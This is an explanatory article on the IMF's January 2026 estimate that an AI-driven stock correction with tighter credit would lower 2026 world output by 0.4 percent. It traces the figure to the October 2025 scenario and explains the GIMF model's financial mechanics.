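# The IMF's January 2026 estimate that an AI-related market correction would cut world growth by 0.4 points

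## What did the IMF say in January 2026, and what does a loss of 0.4 percent mean?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. It publishes its main forecast, the World Economic Outlook (WEO), in full each April and October, with a shorter update each January and July. Every edition gives growth forecasts for the world and the larger economies, then discusses what could push growth above or below them. In January 2026, the IMF said growth might beat the forecast if artificial intelligence (AI) paid off quickly. It also said investment and share prices might fall if AI disappointed, and estimated that this would cut world output in 2026 by 0.4 percent (hereafter the January figure).

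### The statement of 19 January

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026), published on 19 January, forecast world growth of 3.3 percent for 2026, the same as the estimate for 2025, and 3.2 percent for 2027. Three months earlier, the forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent. Tariffs were holding growth back, but a surge of investment in technology made up for much of the damage, with help from government budgets, lower interest rates and easy credit.

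The IMF was worried about that reliance on a few industries. Its staff described what would happen if AI raised productivity less than companies and investors expect. Investment in the high-tech sector would drop sharply, and firms in other industries would spend less on adopting AI. Share prices, which a handful of technology firms have driven up, would go through a long correction, and households that own shares would feel poorer and spend less. Some equipment would become obsolete before anyone used it, and workers and capital would have to move into other lines of business at some cost. Countries that specialise in exporting technology products would lose orders. Other countries would be affected too, as lenders and investors became cautious and money became harder to raise around the world.

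The IMF called the effect on growth "highly uncertain" and said that it depends on how financial conditions react. "As a reference", it cited a scenario from the October edition, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025), in which "global growth declines by 0.4 percent in 2026 relative to baseline". That scenario includes a moderate correction in AI shares and a general tightening of financial conditions. It differs somewhat from the events the IMF described in January, which begin with productivity gains failing to appear and a slump in investment. The simulation begins with higher borrowing costs and a moderate fall in share prices, and the IMF used it as a rough guide to how much the January events would reduce growth.

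On the same day the IMF published a blog post by Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, its chief economist, and Tobias Adrian, its financial counsellor. They repeated the 0.4 percent figure, again "for reference", and said more plainly that the loss could be larger. A sharper drop in technology investment, weaker productivity gains or a bigger fall in share prices would add to it, with most of the extra damage in the United States and Asia. Households outside the United States would lose wealth too, because foreigners own more US shares than they did a decade ago. Even poor and indebted countries with almost no technology industry would sell less abroad and pay more to borrow. Gourinchas and Adrian estimated that US shares were only about half as overvalued as in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. But they warned that even a modest fall could hurt consumption, because the US stock market has grown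 so much relative to the economy.

Gourinchas also presented the forecast to reporters in Brussels. According to the transcript, the IMF's *Press Conference on the Release of the January 2026 World Economic Outlook* (2026), he introduced the figure as something the IMF had "previously shown", so it did not come from a new simulation. He gave no probability for a correction. For comparison, he cited other losses, also from the October report. Higher tariffs with supply-chain disruption would reduce world output by about 0.3 percent in 2026, and a loss of faith in central banks would reduce it by another 0.3 percent. An AI correction with tighter credit was therefore the largest loss he quantified, though the margin means little after rounding.

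A Bloomberg reporter asked what the IMF was watching for signs of a bursting bubble. Gourinchas named rising debt, opaque financing and uncertainty about who would bear the losses. He said many of the firms investing were quite profitable and had paid for a large part of their investment out of earnings, but their planned investment now far exceeded their cash flow.

Jiji Press' *IMF Raises 2026 Global Growth Forecast to 3.3 Pct* (2026) leaves out some of the IMF's conditions. It reports that growth would fall by roughly 0.4 points if investment slows *or* AI share prices turn down. It omits the general tightening of financial conditions and seems to suggest that either event alone would cause the whole loss, which the IMF did not claim.

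### Baseline, scenario and spread

A baseline is a central forecast, or what the forecaster expects if none of the listed risks occurs. The IMF builds its baseline from the bottom up, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on its database. Country teams make their own projections, then staff add these up and return the totals to the teams, which adjust their projections until the numbers agree.

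To build a scenario, economists pick some shocks, feed them into a model of the world economy and record how far output moves from the baseline. The result depends on the shocks they chose and does not measure how likely those shocks are. In October 2025 the IMF also published probabilities, using a different method based on the pattern of past surprises. It estimated about a 25 percent chance that world growth in 2026 would fall below 2 percent for any reason. Neither that estimate nor the January figure shows how likely an AI correction is.

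A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. A corporate spread is the extra interest a company pays compared with a safe government on similar debt. If the government borrows at 4 percent and a company at 5.5 percent, the spread is 1.5 points, or 150 basis points. Spreads widen when investors become more worried about not getting their money back. In the October scenario, they widen by 50 basis points in advanced economies and China, and by 100 in other emerging markets. For a company that needs to borrow $1 billion, an extra 50 basis points adds $5 million of interest a year, which may be enough to make a barely profitable project not worth doing.

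### A lower level of output, or slower growth?

On 19 January, the IMF wrote in the Update and the blog post that *growth* would fall by 0.4 percent, while Gourinchas told reporters that *output* would. Taken literally, the written version means a drop of only about 0.013 percentage points, since 0.4 percent of a 3.3 percent growth rate is about 0.013. The spoken version is accurate, because in the October report IMF staff gave the scenario's results as percentage differences from the baseline level of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year).

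For the first year the two come to nearly the same thing. Set world output in 2025 at 100. On the January baseline it reaches 103.3 in 2026. A level 0.4 percent lower is 103.3 × 0.996, or 102.9, so growth for the year is 2.9 percent in place of 3.3. More generally, if baseline growth is *g* and output ends up a fraction *x* below baseline, growth becomes

(1 + *g*)(1 − *x*) − 1 = *g* − *x*(1 + *g*).

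Growth therefore falls by *x*(1 + *g*), which is 0.41 points here. The shortcut works because 2025 is over, so the shock cannot change the starting point and the whole loss of level appears as lost growth.

Strictly, the 0.4 points should be subtracted from 3.1 percent, the October 2025 forecast that IMF staff used in the simulation, which gives 2.7 percent. By October 2026, the IMF had lowered its 3.3 percent forecast for the year to 3.1 percent, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026).

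World growth of 2.7 or 2.9 percent would be the weakest since 2020, but far from a global slump. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) shows average growth of 3.3 percent from 2008 to 2017, growth of 3.0 percent in 2019 and a fall in output of 2.7 percent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Growth has been at least 3.3 percent every year since. A loss of 0.4 points is also only about twice the size of an ordinary forecast revision. The IMF changed its 2026 forecast by 0.2 points between October and January.

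The timing of a crash also affects the figure, because annual growth compares a full year's output with the previous year's. If output stayed at baseline through September and then fell 1.6 percent below it for the last quarter, the loss for the year would still be 0.4 percent. A crash late in 2026 could therefore be much more severe than the January figure suggests but barely lower growth for 2026, with most of the damage appearing in 2027.

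The difference between a lower level of output and lower growth appears after the first year. The table below shows three paths that all begin with the same 0.4 percent loss. It uses the IMF's January forecasts for 2026 and 2027 and assumes, purely for illustration, that baseline growth stays at 3.2 percent afterwards.

| Path | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Output below baseline in 2027 | Output below baseline in 2035 |
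|---|---|---|---|---|
| The economy makes up the loss in 2027 | 2.9% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The loss stays at 0.4 percent | 2.9% | 3.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Growth stays 0.4 points lower every year | 2.9% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

On the middle path, growth returns to normal within a year, but the world stays slightly poorer than it would have been. On the last path, the loss accumulates to nearly ten times its original size. The January figure covers only 2026, so it is consistent with any of these paths.

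The same distinction matters when comparing the IMF's estimates of AI's possible gains and losses. In the Update, the IMF estimated that rapid adoption of AI could raise world growth by as much as 0.3 points in 2026 and by 0.1 to 0.8 points *per year* over the medium term, depending on how fast countries adopt it and how ready they are. Five years of that would leave output roughly 0.5 to 4 percent higher. The 0.3 points can't be compared directly with the 0.4 percent loss, because they are only the first year of a lasting gain and the IMF gave no medium-term range for the loss.

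### The loss in dollars, and how much the United States counts

The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (October 2025) puts world output for 2026 at $123.6 trillion at market exchange rates, so a loss of 0.4 percent is about $494 billion. The loss is $505 billion using the slightly higher world total in the IMF's April 2026 tables, and $473 billion using the World Bank's estimate for 2025, in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Half a trillion dollars is a fair summary. Rounding matters more than the choice of source, since a figure printed as 0.4 could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45, or roughly $430 billion to $560 billion.

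This loss consists of goods and services that would not be produced that year. Shareholders' losses on paper are separate and would be much larger. US shares are worth more than twice US annual output, so a 1 percent fall in their price would erase about $700 billion.

The dollar conversion is complicated by how the IMF calculates world growth. It averages countries' growth rates, weighting each country by its GDP at purchasing power parity rather than at market exchange rates, according to the method notes in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). A purchasing-power-parity exchange rate is the rate at which a sum of money would buy the same amount of goods and services in two countries. A haircut in India costs far less than one in the United States, so converting rupees at the market rate understates India's output. Purchasing-power rates correct for this, which gives most poorer countries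 more weight.

Callen, in *Purchasing Power Parity*, an explainer for the IMF's magazine, notes that weighting countries by purchasing power parity instead of market exchange rates makes a big difference to measured world growth but little to that of the advanced economies as a group. China and India grow quickly and have much larger weights at purchasing power parity. The IMF's January forecast for world growth in 2026 was 3.3 percent using its usual purchasing-power weights and 2.8 percent at market exchange rates.

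The United States is the country whose weight matters most in an AI downturn. Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a chart of the IMF's October 2025 data, lists US output in 2026 as $31.8 trillion. That is about 26 percent of the world total at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the US figure is unchanged because the US dollar is the unit of account, but the world total rises to $219.2 trillion, so the US share falls to 14.5 percent. A 1 percent loss of US output therefore lowers world output by 0.26 percent at market rates and by just under 0.15 percent at purchasing power parity.

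If the January figure follows the IMF's usual weights and the whole loss fell on the United States, US output would end up about 2.8 percent below baseline. The IMF expected the US economy to grow by 2.4 percent in 2026, so it would shrink instead, and the lost output would be worth some $880 billion. If every country lost the same 0.4 percent, the total would be the $494 billion above, and that loss alone would not bring any large economy near a recession. The IMF's figure is consistent with either case, so the dollar loss and the risk of recession depend a good deal on which countries the simulated shocks hit.

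## Where does the 0.4 figure come from?

The January figure goes back to Box 1.2 of the October 2025 WEO, a five-page section of the opening chapter, *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025). IMF economists Jared Bebee, Dirk Muir and Rafael Portillo wrote the box. The economists simulated one scenario that is bad for world output (Scenario A) and one that is good for it (Scenario B). Scenario A has five groups of shocks, or layers, and a fall in AI shares is one part of one layer. All five together lower world output in 2026 by 1.2 percent. The economists did not report a 0.4 percent loss for any layer, so readers have to infer how the IMF arrived at the January figure.

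### The five layers of Scenario A

The economists ran simulations in the IMF's Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal model (GIMF), with the world divided into ten regions. They started with tariffs, then added the other layers one at a time and recorded how far output moved from the baseline.

In the tariff layer, the United States permanently raises its tariffs at the end of 2025, by close to 30 percentage points on goods from China and about 10 on goods from the rest of emerging Asia, the euro area and Japan. No country retaliates, but supply chain disruptions lower productivity by 1 percent for two years in the industries most involved in trade, which account for about a fifth of world output. World output falls 0.3 percent below baseline in 2026, and the loss grows until 2028.

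Next, people in many countries start to expect higher inflation in 2026 and 2027, because of tariffs, the price surge after the pandemic and doubts about the independence of central banks. One-year expectations rise by 0.5 points in the United States, 0.6 points in emerging markets where inflation is already above target, and about 0.25 points in most other countries. Central banks raise interest rates, prices rise faster than wages, and world output falls by another 0.3 percent.

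Investors then begin to doubt that the world can absorb so much public debt, so governments have to pay more to borrow. The term premium, the extra yield investors demand for holding long-term instead of short-term government debt, rises by 100 basis points everywhere except China and stays there for ten years. The underlying global real interest rate also rises gradually, by up to 50 basis points, and the increase is permanent.

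AI appears only in the fourth layer, a tightening of financial conditions that makes it harder and more expensive to raise money. In 2026, corporate spreads widen by 100 basis points in emerging markets other than China, and by 50 basis points in China and the advanced economies. US share prices go through a "modest decline", "reflecting in part a correction of AI stock valuations". The tightening lasts two years. The economists did not say how far share prices fall or how much of the fall comes from AI companies. They described this layer as amplifying the other shocks, so in Scenario A the fall in AI shares accompanies a trade war and rising inflation and bond yields but does not set them off.

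Finally, foreign investors want fewer US assets. The United States has long borrowed cheaply because people worldwide want to hold dollars and US securities. In this layer, it loses part of that advantage for 20 years and has to offer returns up to 80 basis points higher. US output falls somewhat. Investors move their money to other regions, which lowers interest rates there and raises output a little in the euro area and China.

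| Layer | How long the shock lasts | Effect on world output in 2026 | Where it hurts most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tariffs and supply disruption | Tariffs permanent, disruption two years | −0.3% | China, among the countries facing tariffs |
| Higher inflation expectations | Two years | −0.3% | The United States and emerging markets with high inflation |
| Higher government bond yields | Ten years for term premiums, permanent for the real interest rate | −0.6%, together with financial conditions | Emerging markets other than China |
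| Tighter financial conditions | Two years | Included in the −0.6% above | Emerging markets other than China |
| Lower demand for US assets | 20 years | About 0, by subtraction | The United States |
| All five layers | | −1.2% | The United States |

The regional results help show whether a 0.4 percent loss for the world could hide a US recession. In the combined layer of bond yields and financial conditions, the United States and the euro area lose about as much as the world average. Emerging markets other than China lose more, because their spreads widen by twice as much. The US loss from this layer is therefore around 0.6 percent. The IMF expected the US economy to grow by 2.1 percent in 2026, so a loss of that size would slow growth but not make the economy shrink. The economists applied the same rise in spreads to every advanced economy, so this estimate probably understates the US loss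 from a crash centred on US technology companies.

### How 0.6 percent becomes 0.4

The economists reported only the combined effect of bond yields and financial conditions, which lowers global investment by 3 percent and world output by 0.6 percent in 2026. A month later, Takashi Nagaoka, who directs the IMF's regional office for Asia and the Pacific, presented the scenario at a seminar in Tokyo. His chart, in *World Economic Outlook and the Asia Pacific Region* (Nagaoka 2025), also combines the two effects.

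The published losses add up to the box's total of 1.2 percent, with 0.3 percent from tariffs, 0.3 percent from inflation expectations and 0.6 percent from the combined layer. That leaves about zero for lower demand for US assets, which makes sense if US losses and foreign gains roughly cancel out.

The January figure is most likely the part of the 0.6 percent that comes from tighter financial conditions. In the January Update, the IMF described a correction in AI shares "as part of a general tightening of financial conditions". Only the fourth layer matches that description. The figure cannot cover the whole of Scenario A, where the loss is three times as large.

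The losses that Gourinchas quoted in Brussels point the same way. He gave 0.3 percent for tariffs and supply disruption, 0.3 percent for weaker trust in central banks and 0.4 percent for the AI correction with tighter credit. According to the IMF transcript, the central-bank loss combines higher inflation expectations with lower demand for US assets. The three losses therefore cover every layer except higher government bond yields. They add up to 1.0 percent, so the amount left over for bond yields is

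1.2 − (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.2 percent.

The combined layer would then consist of 0.4 percent from financial conditions and 0.2 percent from bond yields. Because the IMF rounds its numbers, the actual contribution from bond yields could be about 0.1 to 0.3 percent.

This is an inference, because IMF staff did not publish the split in October or explain it in January. Gourinchas was also imprecise when he told reporters that the tariff scenario included "some amount of retaliation", since the economists had assumed none.

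The IMF's April 2026 scenario "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues" offers a partial check on the 0.4 figure (*risk off* is traders' slang for investors fleeing to safe assets). This time, staff reported the effects of financial conditions and term premiums separately. Lower share prices and tighter credit reduced world output by 0.6 to 0.7 percent. The assumed shock was larger than in October, with US shares falling by 20 percent, shares elsewhere by 15 percent, and US corporate spreads widening by 75 basis points. A loss of 0.4 percent from the milder October shock is therefore believable.

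The term premiums fit less well. In the April scenario, they rise temporarily by 30 to 50 basis points in advanced economies and 75 to 100 in emerging markets, which lowers world output by 0.3 percent in 2026. In the October scenario, they rise by 100 basis points in every advanced economy for ten years. That should cause a bigger loss, but the subtraction leaves only about 0.2 percent. This may be partly because the October shock excluded China. IMF staff also adjust GIMF between editions, so the same shock may produce different losses. Still, the mismatch makes the inference a little less certain.

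A loss of 0.4 percent appears elsewhere in the box and is easy to pick up by mistake. There, higher inflation expectations lower US activity by about 0.4 percent in 2026 and world activity by 0.3 percent. This effect is unrelated to AI or share prices.

If the January figure comes from financial conditions alone, the loss is probably fairly short-lived. The combined layer lowers output by about 1.5 percent in the long run, which the economists define as at least 50 years ahead. But they assumed that the financial tightening ends after two years, while the rise in the world's real interest rate is permanent. Most of the lasting loss therefore seems to come from the cost of public debt, which the IMF left out when it cited 0.4 percent.

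### Very little of the simulation is about AI

The only AI element in Scenario A is a part, of unstated size, of a modest fall in US share prices. The scenario includes no direct cut to AI investment and no disappointment about AI productivity. The January wording makes the AI element sound slightly bigger, because a "modest decline" in US shares, partly due to AI, became a "moderate correction" in AI shares. Both descriptions could be true, since AI shares are only part of the market and could fall further than the average.

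Investment falls in the simulation because finance becomes more expensive. A company that planned to build a data centre faces the same increase in borrowing costs as one that planned a cement works. But companies could also cancel data centres because they no longer expect them to earn enough, even while credit is still cheap. Scenario A does not include a shock of this kind.

Lower household spending also seems to explain little of the loss, though a large part of the January warning was that shareholders would feel poorer and spend less. Investment makes up roughly a quarter of world output, so a 3 percent fall in investment would lower output by about 0.75 percent, more than the 0.6 percent fall in the combined layer. On this rough arithmetic, consumption and government spending hold steady or rise slightly, perhaps because inflation falls by 0.2 points and central banks can lower interest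 rates.

Gourinchas and Adrian acknowledged some of these limits in their IMF blog post, *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026), when they warned that the loss could be larger. Scenario A omits the weaker productivity gains they had in mind and includes lower technology investment and falling share prices only in a mild or indirect form.

The economists modelled the benefits of AI much more directly, by entering higher investment and productivity into the model as shocks. In Scenario B, countries invest more in AI equipment and software, with the largest increases in the United States and China. AI also raises productivity worldwide by about 0.8 percent over ten years, which the IMF placed at the lower end of existing estimates. Countries gain more if their jobs are easier to automate and they are better prepared to adopt AI. World investment rises by an extra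 1.5 percent over 2026 and 2027, and world output is about 0.3 percent higher in 2026.

The rest of Scenario B assumes that the United States removes the tariffs it has imposed since January 2025, its trading partners do the same for US exports, and companies face less uncertainty about trade policy. With AI included, world output rises by about 1 percent in 2026 and about 2 percent in the long run. AI accounts for 1.4 points of the long-run gain, twice as much as lower tariffs do.

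The 0.3 percent gain in 2026 matches the one the IMF quoted in January as the possible benefit of AI, next to the 0.4 percent loss. The gain assumes that companies invest more in AI and it makes workers more productive, while the loss assumes that money becomes harder to raise, so the two figures are not opposite outcomes of the same scenario. The October box did not include a proper counterpart to the gain, which would have simulated lower AI investment and weaker productivity.

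IMF staff came closer in April 2026 with a scenario called "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues". In it, lower expectations of AI's effect on productivity directly cause a sharp drop in technology investment. Total US investment falls 3 percent below the IMF's forecast in 2026, enough to undo the recent surge. The table compares this scenario with the part of Scenario A that the January figure seems to be based on.

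| | Financial conditions in Scenario A (October 2025) | "AI Disappoints, Risk Off Ensues" (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cut to technology investment | None | Yes, lowering total US investment by 3% |
| Fall in US share prices | "Modest", size not printed | 20% |
| Fall in share prices elsewhere | None listed | 15% |
| Rise in corporate spreads, United States | 50 basis points | 75 basis points |
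| Rise in term premiums | In a separate layer | 30–50 basis points in advanced economies, 75–100 in emerging markets |
| Effect on world output in 2026 | −0.4%, by inference | −1.2% |

The April loss is three times the January figure, mostly because the April scenario has a larger fall in share prices and adds bond yields. The cut to technology investment lowers world output by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Asian exporters bear part of that loss because the United States imports so much of its AI equipment. US output ends up 1.5 percent lower, euro area output 1 percent lower and Chinese output 0.3 percent lower.

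The world loss of 1.2 percent happens to equal the one in Scenario A, where tariffs and inflation expectations cause half the loss. A reader who sees 1.2 percent attributed to an IMF scenario therefore needs to know which edition it comes from.

### The probabilities in the box come from another model

Box 1.2 opens with the economists' estimates of a 25 percent chance of world growth below 2 percent and a roughly 30 percent chance of a US recession in 2026. The scenarios begin on the next page, but these figures are not the odds of Scenario A or of an AI crash.

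The economists calculated a range of possible growth rates with a different model, the Group of Twenty (G20) model, named after the group of large economies. They used it to work out which shocks had hit these economies in the past, then drew from those shocks to see how far growth might stray from the forecast. They tilted the results towards bad outcomes to match the IMF's separate assessment of financial risks to growth. The method doesn't identify what would cause any of these growth rates.

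They define a recession as US growth below 0.8 percent for the whole of 2026, which is about what a shallow recession beginning in the first quarter would produce. Growth that low would count as a recession whether it was caused by an AI crash, an oil shock, a trade war or a banking crisis.

The January figure would also leave world growth well above the 2 percent threshold. The October forecast for 2026 was 3.1 percent, so a loss of 0.4 points would leave growth at 2.7 percent. Scenario A as a whole would lower it to 1.9 percent, just below the threshold. The chance of growth of 2.7 percent or less, for any reason, must be higher than 25 percent, and the chance that AI would be the reason is unknown.

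In April 2026, the IMF raised its estimate of the chance of a US recession that year to about 35 percent, using a slightly higher threshold of 1 percent growth. The chance of world growth below 2 percent stayed at 25 percent. The edition was titled *Global Economy in the Shadow of War*, and staff emphasized the oil shocks of the 1970s when calculating the new odds. Opinions about AI could have changed completely in those six months without affecting these estimates much.

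### How a tariff scenario became the cost of an AI crash

When the October report came out, journalists covered Scenario A as a trade story. BNN Bloomberg's *IMF lifts growth outlook on more benign tariffs* (2025), a Reuters report, said higher tariffs would take 0.3 points off world growth in 2026. It then added the effects of inflation expectations, interest rates and lower demand for US assets to reach a total loss of 1.2 points in 2026 and 1.8 by 2027. It did not mention AI shares when describing the scenario.

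The IMF had encouraged this reading. In the main text of the October chapter, staff warned that an AI bust could be as severe as the dot-com crash of 2000–01, with private lenders exposed and a slow recovery afterwards, but they gave no figure for it. *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* (2025), an IMF blog post published the same day, gives a number for the loss from tariffs but describes the danger from AI only in words. So does the summary of that day's briefing, the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2025).

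By January, China and the United States had agreed to lower their tariffs on each other until November 2026, and investors had spent part of the autumn worrying about whether AI companies would earn enough. The IMF moved AI to the top of its list of risks. It probably wanted a number to go with the warning, and the closest one it had was the estimated effect of the financial-conditions layer in a scenario built around tariffs.

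The IMF then called this layer "a scenario", which made it sound like a complete simulation of an AI downturn, and many news reports dropped the remaining conditions. Financial News (2026), a Korean outlet relaying the Financial Times, reported that world growth would fall by 0.4 points if AI investment declined and technology shares fell. This version adds an investment slump and leaves out tighter credit. Nation Thailand's *IMF keeps Thailand at 1.6% growth; warns on AI stocks bubble* (2026) attributed the whole 0.4 points to a correction in AI-related shares. Jiji Press did trace the number to the October report.

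These versions are likely to be wrong in different directions. If AI shares fell without making borrowing more expensive for companies around the world, the loss would probably be less than 0.4 percent, because more expensive borrowing seems to cause most of the loss in the simulation. A slump in AI investment together with a fall in shares could easily cause a loss of more than 0.4 percent. The April estimate for the investment slump alone is already 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

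## How does the IMF's model turn market stress into lost output?

In GIMF, the IMF model behind Scenario A, market stress lowers output mainly by raising companies' borrowing costs, so they invest less. A fall in share prices can make this worse because it leaves companies with less wealth relative to their debts, and lenders charge more for the extra risk. Government budgets and lower interest rates offset part of the loss.

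### The main parts of GIMF

*The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model (GIMF)* (Laxton, Mursula and colleagues, 2010) sets out the theory behind the model, which the IMF uses to analyse policies and risks and to monitor economies. GIMF is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model, a type of model in which households and companies plan for the future, unexpected shocks upset their plans, and prices, wages and interest rates adjust until supply and demand balance again. *Getting to Know GIMF* (Anderson, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) shows how a five-region version responds to a wide range of shocks. The Bank of Finland's *Global integrated monetary and fiscal model* (2013) is a shorter guide to a six-region version, which the bank had just adopted.

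Each of the ten regions in Scenario A has its own households, companies, government and central bank, and trades with all the others. The regions lend to each other only through bonds in US dollars, so a region that spends more than it earns has to borrow from the rest of the world in dollars. Exchange rates float in most regions, though in Scenario A China limits how far the renminbi moves against the dollar.

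The model has two kinds of household. The first kind can save and borrow, and in the Finnish version plans about 20 years ahead. These households ignore taxes due after that, so they spend more when the government borrows to cut taxes. The second kind can't save or borrow and spends all its after-tax income, so if that income falls by $100, its spending immediately falls by $100.

Companies borrow from banks to buy buildings and equipment. They change their prices slowly because doing so is costly, so when customers buy less, companies cut production first and lower prices later. This is largely why a financial shock reduces output in the short run.

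### Borrowing costs, investment and the policy rate

Three relations matter most when markets come under stress. The equations below are simplified versions of those in GIMF.

GIMF's treatment of lending comes from a 1999 model by Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist, which economists call the financial accelerator. A bank can't tell how well a borrower is doing unless it pays for an audit. If a company earns too little to repay its loan, the bank pays for the audit and takes what is left. It has to charge all its borrowers a little extra to cover these losses. It breaks even if

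(1 − *p*)(1 + *r*ₗ) + *pR* = 1 + *r*.

Here *p* is the share of borrowers who fail, *r*ₗ is the interest rate on loans, *R* is what the bank recovers from each dollar lent to a failed company, and *r* is the rate it pays depositors. If the bank pays depositors 4 percent, 3 percent of borrowers fail, and it recovers 60 cents on the dollar, it has to charge about 5.36 percent on loans, a premium of 136 basis points. If the failure rate rises to 3.2 percent, the premium rises by 9 basis points.

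Companies are more likely to fail if they have large debts and little net worth, which is the value of what they own minus what they owe. The premium can therefore be written as

*s* = *f*(*B*/*N*) + *e*.

The premium is *s*, the company's debt is *B* and its net worth is *N*. The function *f* rises as debt grows relative to net worth. The last term, *e*, is an outside shock, such as a sudden loss of confidence among lenders. The wider corporate spreads in Scenario A probably enter the model as an increase in *e*.

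Bäurle, Lein and Steiner provide some direct evidence for this relation in *Firm net worth, external finance premia and monitoring cost*. They studied Swiss companies from 1998 to 2016, looking at changes in net worth that came from outside causes to separate the effect of low net worth from that of being a bad business. Companies whose net worth fell paid a higher premium. Swiss companies may differ from American technology companies, some of which have a lot of cash.

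The second relation describes how much companies invest:

(*I* − *I*₋₁) / *I*₋₁ = (*Q* − 1) / *φ*.

*I* is investment this year and *I*₋₁ is investment last year. *Q* is what an extra unit of capital is worth to the company, divided by what it costs to buy. Investment grows when *Q* is above 1, because the capital is worth more than its price, and shrinks when *Q* is below 1. The adjustment cost, *φ*, measures how expensive it is to change investment plans quickly. A company that has already hired builders and ordered parts can't stop suddenly without losing money, so a high *φ* spreads the fall in investment over a longer period.

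The premium affects investment through *Q*, because companies value future earnings using an interest rate that includes the premium. A building that will earn $10 million a year forever is worth $100 million at an interest rate of 10 percent. If the rate rises to 10.5 percent, the building's value falls to $99.1 million if the increase lasts two years and to $95.2 million if it is permanent. The financial tightening in Scenario A lasts two years, which helps explain why the loss is fairly mild.

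The third relation is the rule that central banks follow when they set the policy rate:

*i* = *r̄* + *π* + *α*(*π* − *π**).

The policy rate is *i*, forecast inflation is *π* and the inflation target is *π**. The neutral rate, *r̄*, is the interest rate after inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. The positive number *α* measures how strongly the central bank reacts when inflation is off target. If the neutral rate is 1 percent, the target is 2 percent and *α* is 0.5, the policy rate is 3 percent when forecast inflation is on target. If the forecast drops to 1.8 percent, the central bank cuts the rate to 2.7 percent.

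### Following one shock through the economy

A company with $200 million of assets, half of them funded by borrowing, has $100 million of debt and $100 million of net worth. If lenders become nervous and spreads rise by 50 basis points, as they do for advanced economies in Scenario A, the company pays an extra $500,000 of interest a year once it has refinanced its debt.

Share prices fall at the same time, because investors now think the company's assets are worth 2 percent less, or $196 million. The company still owes $100 million, so its net worth falls by 4 percent to $96 million, twice the percentage fall in its assets. Its debt rises from 100 percent to 104.2 percent of its net worth, and lenders raise the premium again.

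The modellers' simulation indicates how large this second increase might be. *The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model* (Benes, Kamenik and colleagues, 2009), a set of slides for an IMF workshop, simulates a temporary rise of 25 basis points in US corporate spreads. Debt rose from 100 to 102.5 percent of net worth, which added about 14 basis points to the premium, or about 5.6 for each extra point of debt relative to net worth. At that rate, the company in the example would pay about 23 basis points more, for a total increase of 73.

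A company with more debt would lose a larger share of its net worth. If it had borrowed $150 million of the $200 million, the same 2 percent fall in asset values would cut its net worth by 8 percent and raise its debt from 300 to 326 percent of net worth. A company without debt would pay no premium. GIMF's results therefore depend on how much debt companies have at the start, and AI companies may have more or less than average.

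The company now cancels some projects. Construction firms and equipment makers sell less, so they need fewer workers and wages fall. Households that can't borrow spend less immediately. Those that can borrow also cut back, because they expect lower wages and dividends. Weaker sales then reduce companies' profits and net worth, which raises the premium again. Each round is smaller than the one before, so the process eventually stops.

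In the 2009 simulation, US investment fell by about 1 percent and the share of companies going bankrupt rose by almost 0.2 points. If the model is linear, meaning a shock twice as large has twice the effect, these results can be scaled up to the spreads in Scenario A.

| | Spreads rise by 25 basis points (2009 simulation) | By 50 basis points (scaled) | By 100 basis points (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
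| Investment | −1% | −2% | −4% |
| Debt relative to net worth, from 100% | 102.5% | 105% | 110% |
| Further rise in the premium, in basis points | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| Share of companies going bankrupt | +0.2 points | +0.4 points | +0.8 points |

Investment makes up about a fifth of US output, so a 2 percent fall in investment would lower US output by about 0.4 percent, before counting any change in consumption or trade. This matches the January figure partly by luck, because the 2009 version included only the United States and Canada, and Americans import some of the equipment they would stop buying. The match still makes it more believable that a rise in spreads of this size could cause such a loss.

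The Bank of Finland simulated a larger shock, in which investors lose confidence in the euro area. The premium on corporate bonds suddenly rises by 2 percentage points, then falls by half over about two years. Government borrowing costs rise by 0.5 to 0.75 points, and the euro weakens slightly. The European Central Bank can't cut interest rates for two years because they are already near zero. Euro area output falls just over 1 percent below baseline over two years. Consumption falls 1 percent over the medium term because people earn less and higher inflation-adjusted interest rates discourage spending. Inflation slows by up to a quarter of a point as companies gradually pass lower wage costs on to customers.

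The effect of the fall in share prices in Scenario A is less clear. In the version of GIMF that the Bank of Finland described, households own the companies in their region and receive dividends, but nobody buys or sells shares, so the IMF economists needed an indirect way to include a stock market decline. They could have lowered companies' net worth, which would raise borrowing costs, or household wealth, which would directly reduce consumption. They did not say in October which they chose. The choice matters because the January warning relied heavily on households feeling poorer.

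### How other countries lose output

If one region invests and consumes less, it also imports less, so its trading partners lose sales. They lose more when that region is a large trading partner. In the two-country version that Benes and colleagues used, Canada sends 80 percent of its exports to the United States, while only about 15 percent of US exports go to Canada. A US slump therefore hurts Canada much more than a Canadian slump hurts the United States.

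Exchange rates shift some of the loss abroad. In the Finnish simulation, a weaker euro makes European goods cheaper for foreigners and imports more expensive for Europeans, so the euro area exports more and imports less. The shock also changes interest rates worldwide. Even so, US output falls by only 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the euro area's loss.

In Scenario A, the IMF economists raised spreads in every region at once, so no region could make up for weak demand at home by exporting more to the others. This may be why the January figure is larger than the Finnish result would suggest. A 50 basis point rise is a quarter of the Finnish shock to corporate premiums, so simple scaling implies a fall in output of about 0.25 percent. That figure also includes the effects of the higher government yields and blocked interest-rate cuts in the Finnish simulation. The larger rise in emerging-market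 spreads would add to the difference.

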